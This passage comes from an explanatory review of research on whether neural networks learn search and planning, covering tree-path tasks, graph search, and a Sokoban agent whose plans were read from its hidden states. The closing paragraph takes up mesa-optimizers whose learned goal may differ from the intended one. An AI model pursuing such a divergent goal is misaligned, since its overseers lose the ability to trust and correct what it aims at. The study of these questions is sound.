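2. Each later layer looks up the parent of the node it has reached, so the network can climb up to five levels.
3. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes, using spare positions in the input as working memory, and joins the pieces that overlap.
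4. If this is not enough, a rule of thumb favors children of the current node that have children of their own.

To test the second step, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of attention heads with their output on other trees that had the same node at the relevant level. The network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps. Changing the contents of the spare positions had little effect on performance on these paths but a large effect on longer ones.

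This is a general procedure, but it involves very little search. A node can have several children but only one parent, so a network that climbs from the goal never has to choose between paths. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same fact to explain how a network can solve the task by following connections backward and then reversing the path. The extra climbs are the closest the network comes to exploring options, but it picks most of their starting points by position, before it reads the goal.

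Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only the finished network, so they do not report whether the procedure appeared late. They argue that memorization is infeasible because there are more than 10²⁰ possible trees. The network could not have memorized all of them, but it could still have memorized some of its training trees before it generalized. Weight decay was weak enough that an unused weight would need about 30 passes through the data to shrink by half.

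Graphs are a harder test because they can have several routes and dead ends. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers that had to choose the next step toward a goal in a graph without loops. For every point in the graph, the successful networks built up a set of the other points reachable from it. If point 3 was reachable from 1 and point 5 from 3, the next layer could add 5 to the set for 1. These sets can double in size with each layer. This is much closer to search, because the network explores many routes at once, although it follows the same steps for every graph.

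The networks learned this only from examples balanced to make shortcuts useless. With ordinary random graphs, they did badly when the goal was many steps away. The loss also plateaued before they found the solution, but this was not delayed generalization because every training example was new, as in Gopalani and Hu's experiments. Larger networks reached the plateau sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to find the solution. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* had predicted stronger and faster grokking in larger models.

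Whether a network learns a general method or a shortcut can also depend on its training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a simplified transformer can tell if two points in a graph are connected. With L layers, the model can handle graphs in which the shortest route between any two connected points takes at most 3^L steps (nine for two layers). The paper proves that the model learns the exact method if most training graphs are within this limit, while graphs beyond it push the model toward a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. Training can therefore fail to find a compact general solution even when one exists.

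Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, trained a two-layer transformer to explore graphs with loops and dead ends, writing down each move. One attention head favors neighbors the search hasn't visited, and another gives a lower score to the node it came from, so the network turns back only at a dead end. The network does search, but its training examples demonstrated the search move by move, and the researchers had fixed much of the network in advance. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to search by imitation, but it doesn't show that training favors search when other solutions are available.

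Some of the success in this experiment came late. The network learned early to choose correctly in most test situations, but took about 500 times as long to do so at points with a connection straight back to where the search had come from. The training graphs contained no such connections, so this was a late gain on an out-of-distribution test, not delayed generalization in the strict sense.

### Planning in games

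The best evidence that a network can learn to plan without demonstrations comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error. They could read from its hidden states where it would move and which way it would push each box. The agent built its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When a route was blocked, it often replaced the route with a longer one.

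The agent also acted on these plans. Bush and colleagues changed its hidden states to make it plan a long route where a short one was available. In levels where the long route meant more walking, changing the last layer made the agent take that route and solve the puzzle 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In levels where the long route meant pushing a box further, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

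Bush and colleagues report that the agent's ability to improve a plan with extra time arose early in training. The agent trained on 250 million moves, and they examined a copy from every million moves for the first 50 million. Copies with clearer plans gained more from five extra turns of computation before moving. The agent's design may have helped, because it carries information from one move to the next and repeats its computation three times per move. Hubinger and colleagues had expected this kind of memory to make learned search more likely.

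The planning has limits. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network whose plan faded after 10 to 15 squares on a much larger board. In chess, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that a strong network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned habits can override this look-ahead, so finding search inside a network is not enough to predict its behavior.

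A network that searches may still have no objective of its own that could differ from the intended one. In the tree and graph tasks, the input includes the goal. The Sokoban agent had to learn what to aim for, which makes it more like the mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Bush and colleagues' experiments show that the agent plans, but were not designed to test whether it would pursue a different goal when the puzzle changed, as the agent trained on red doors might.
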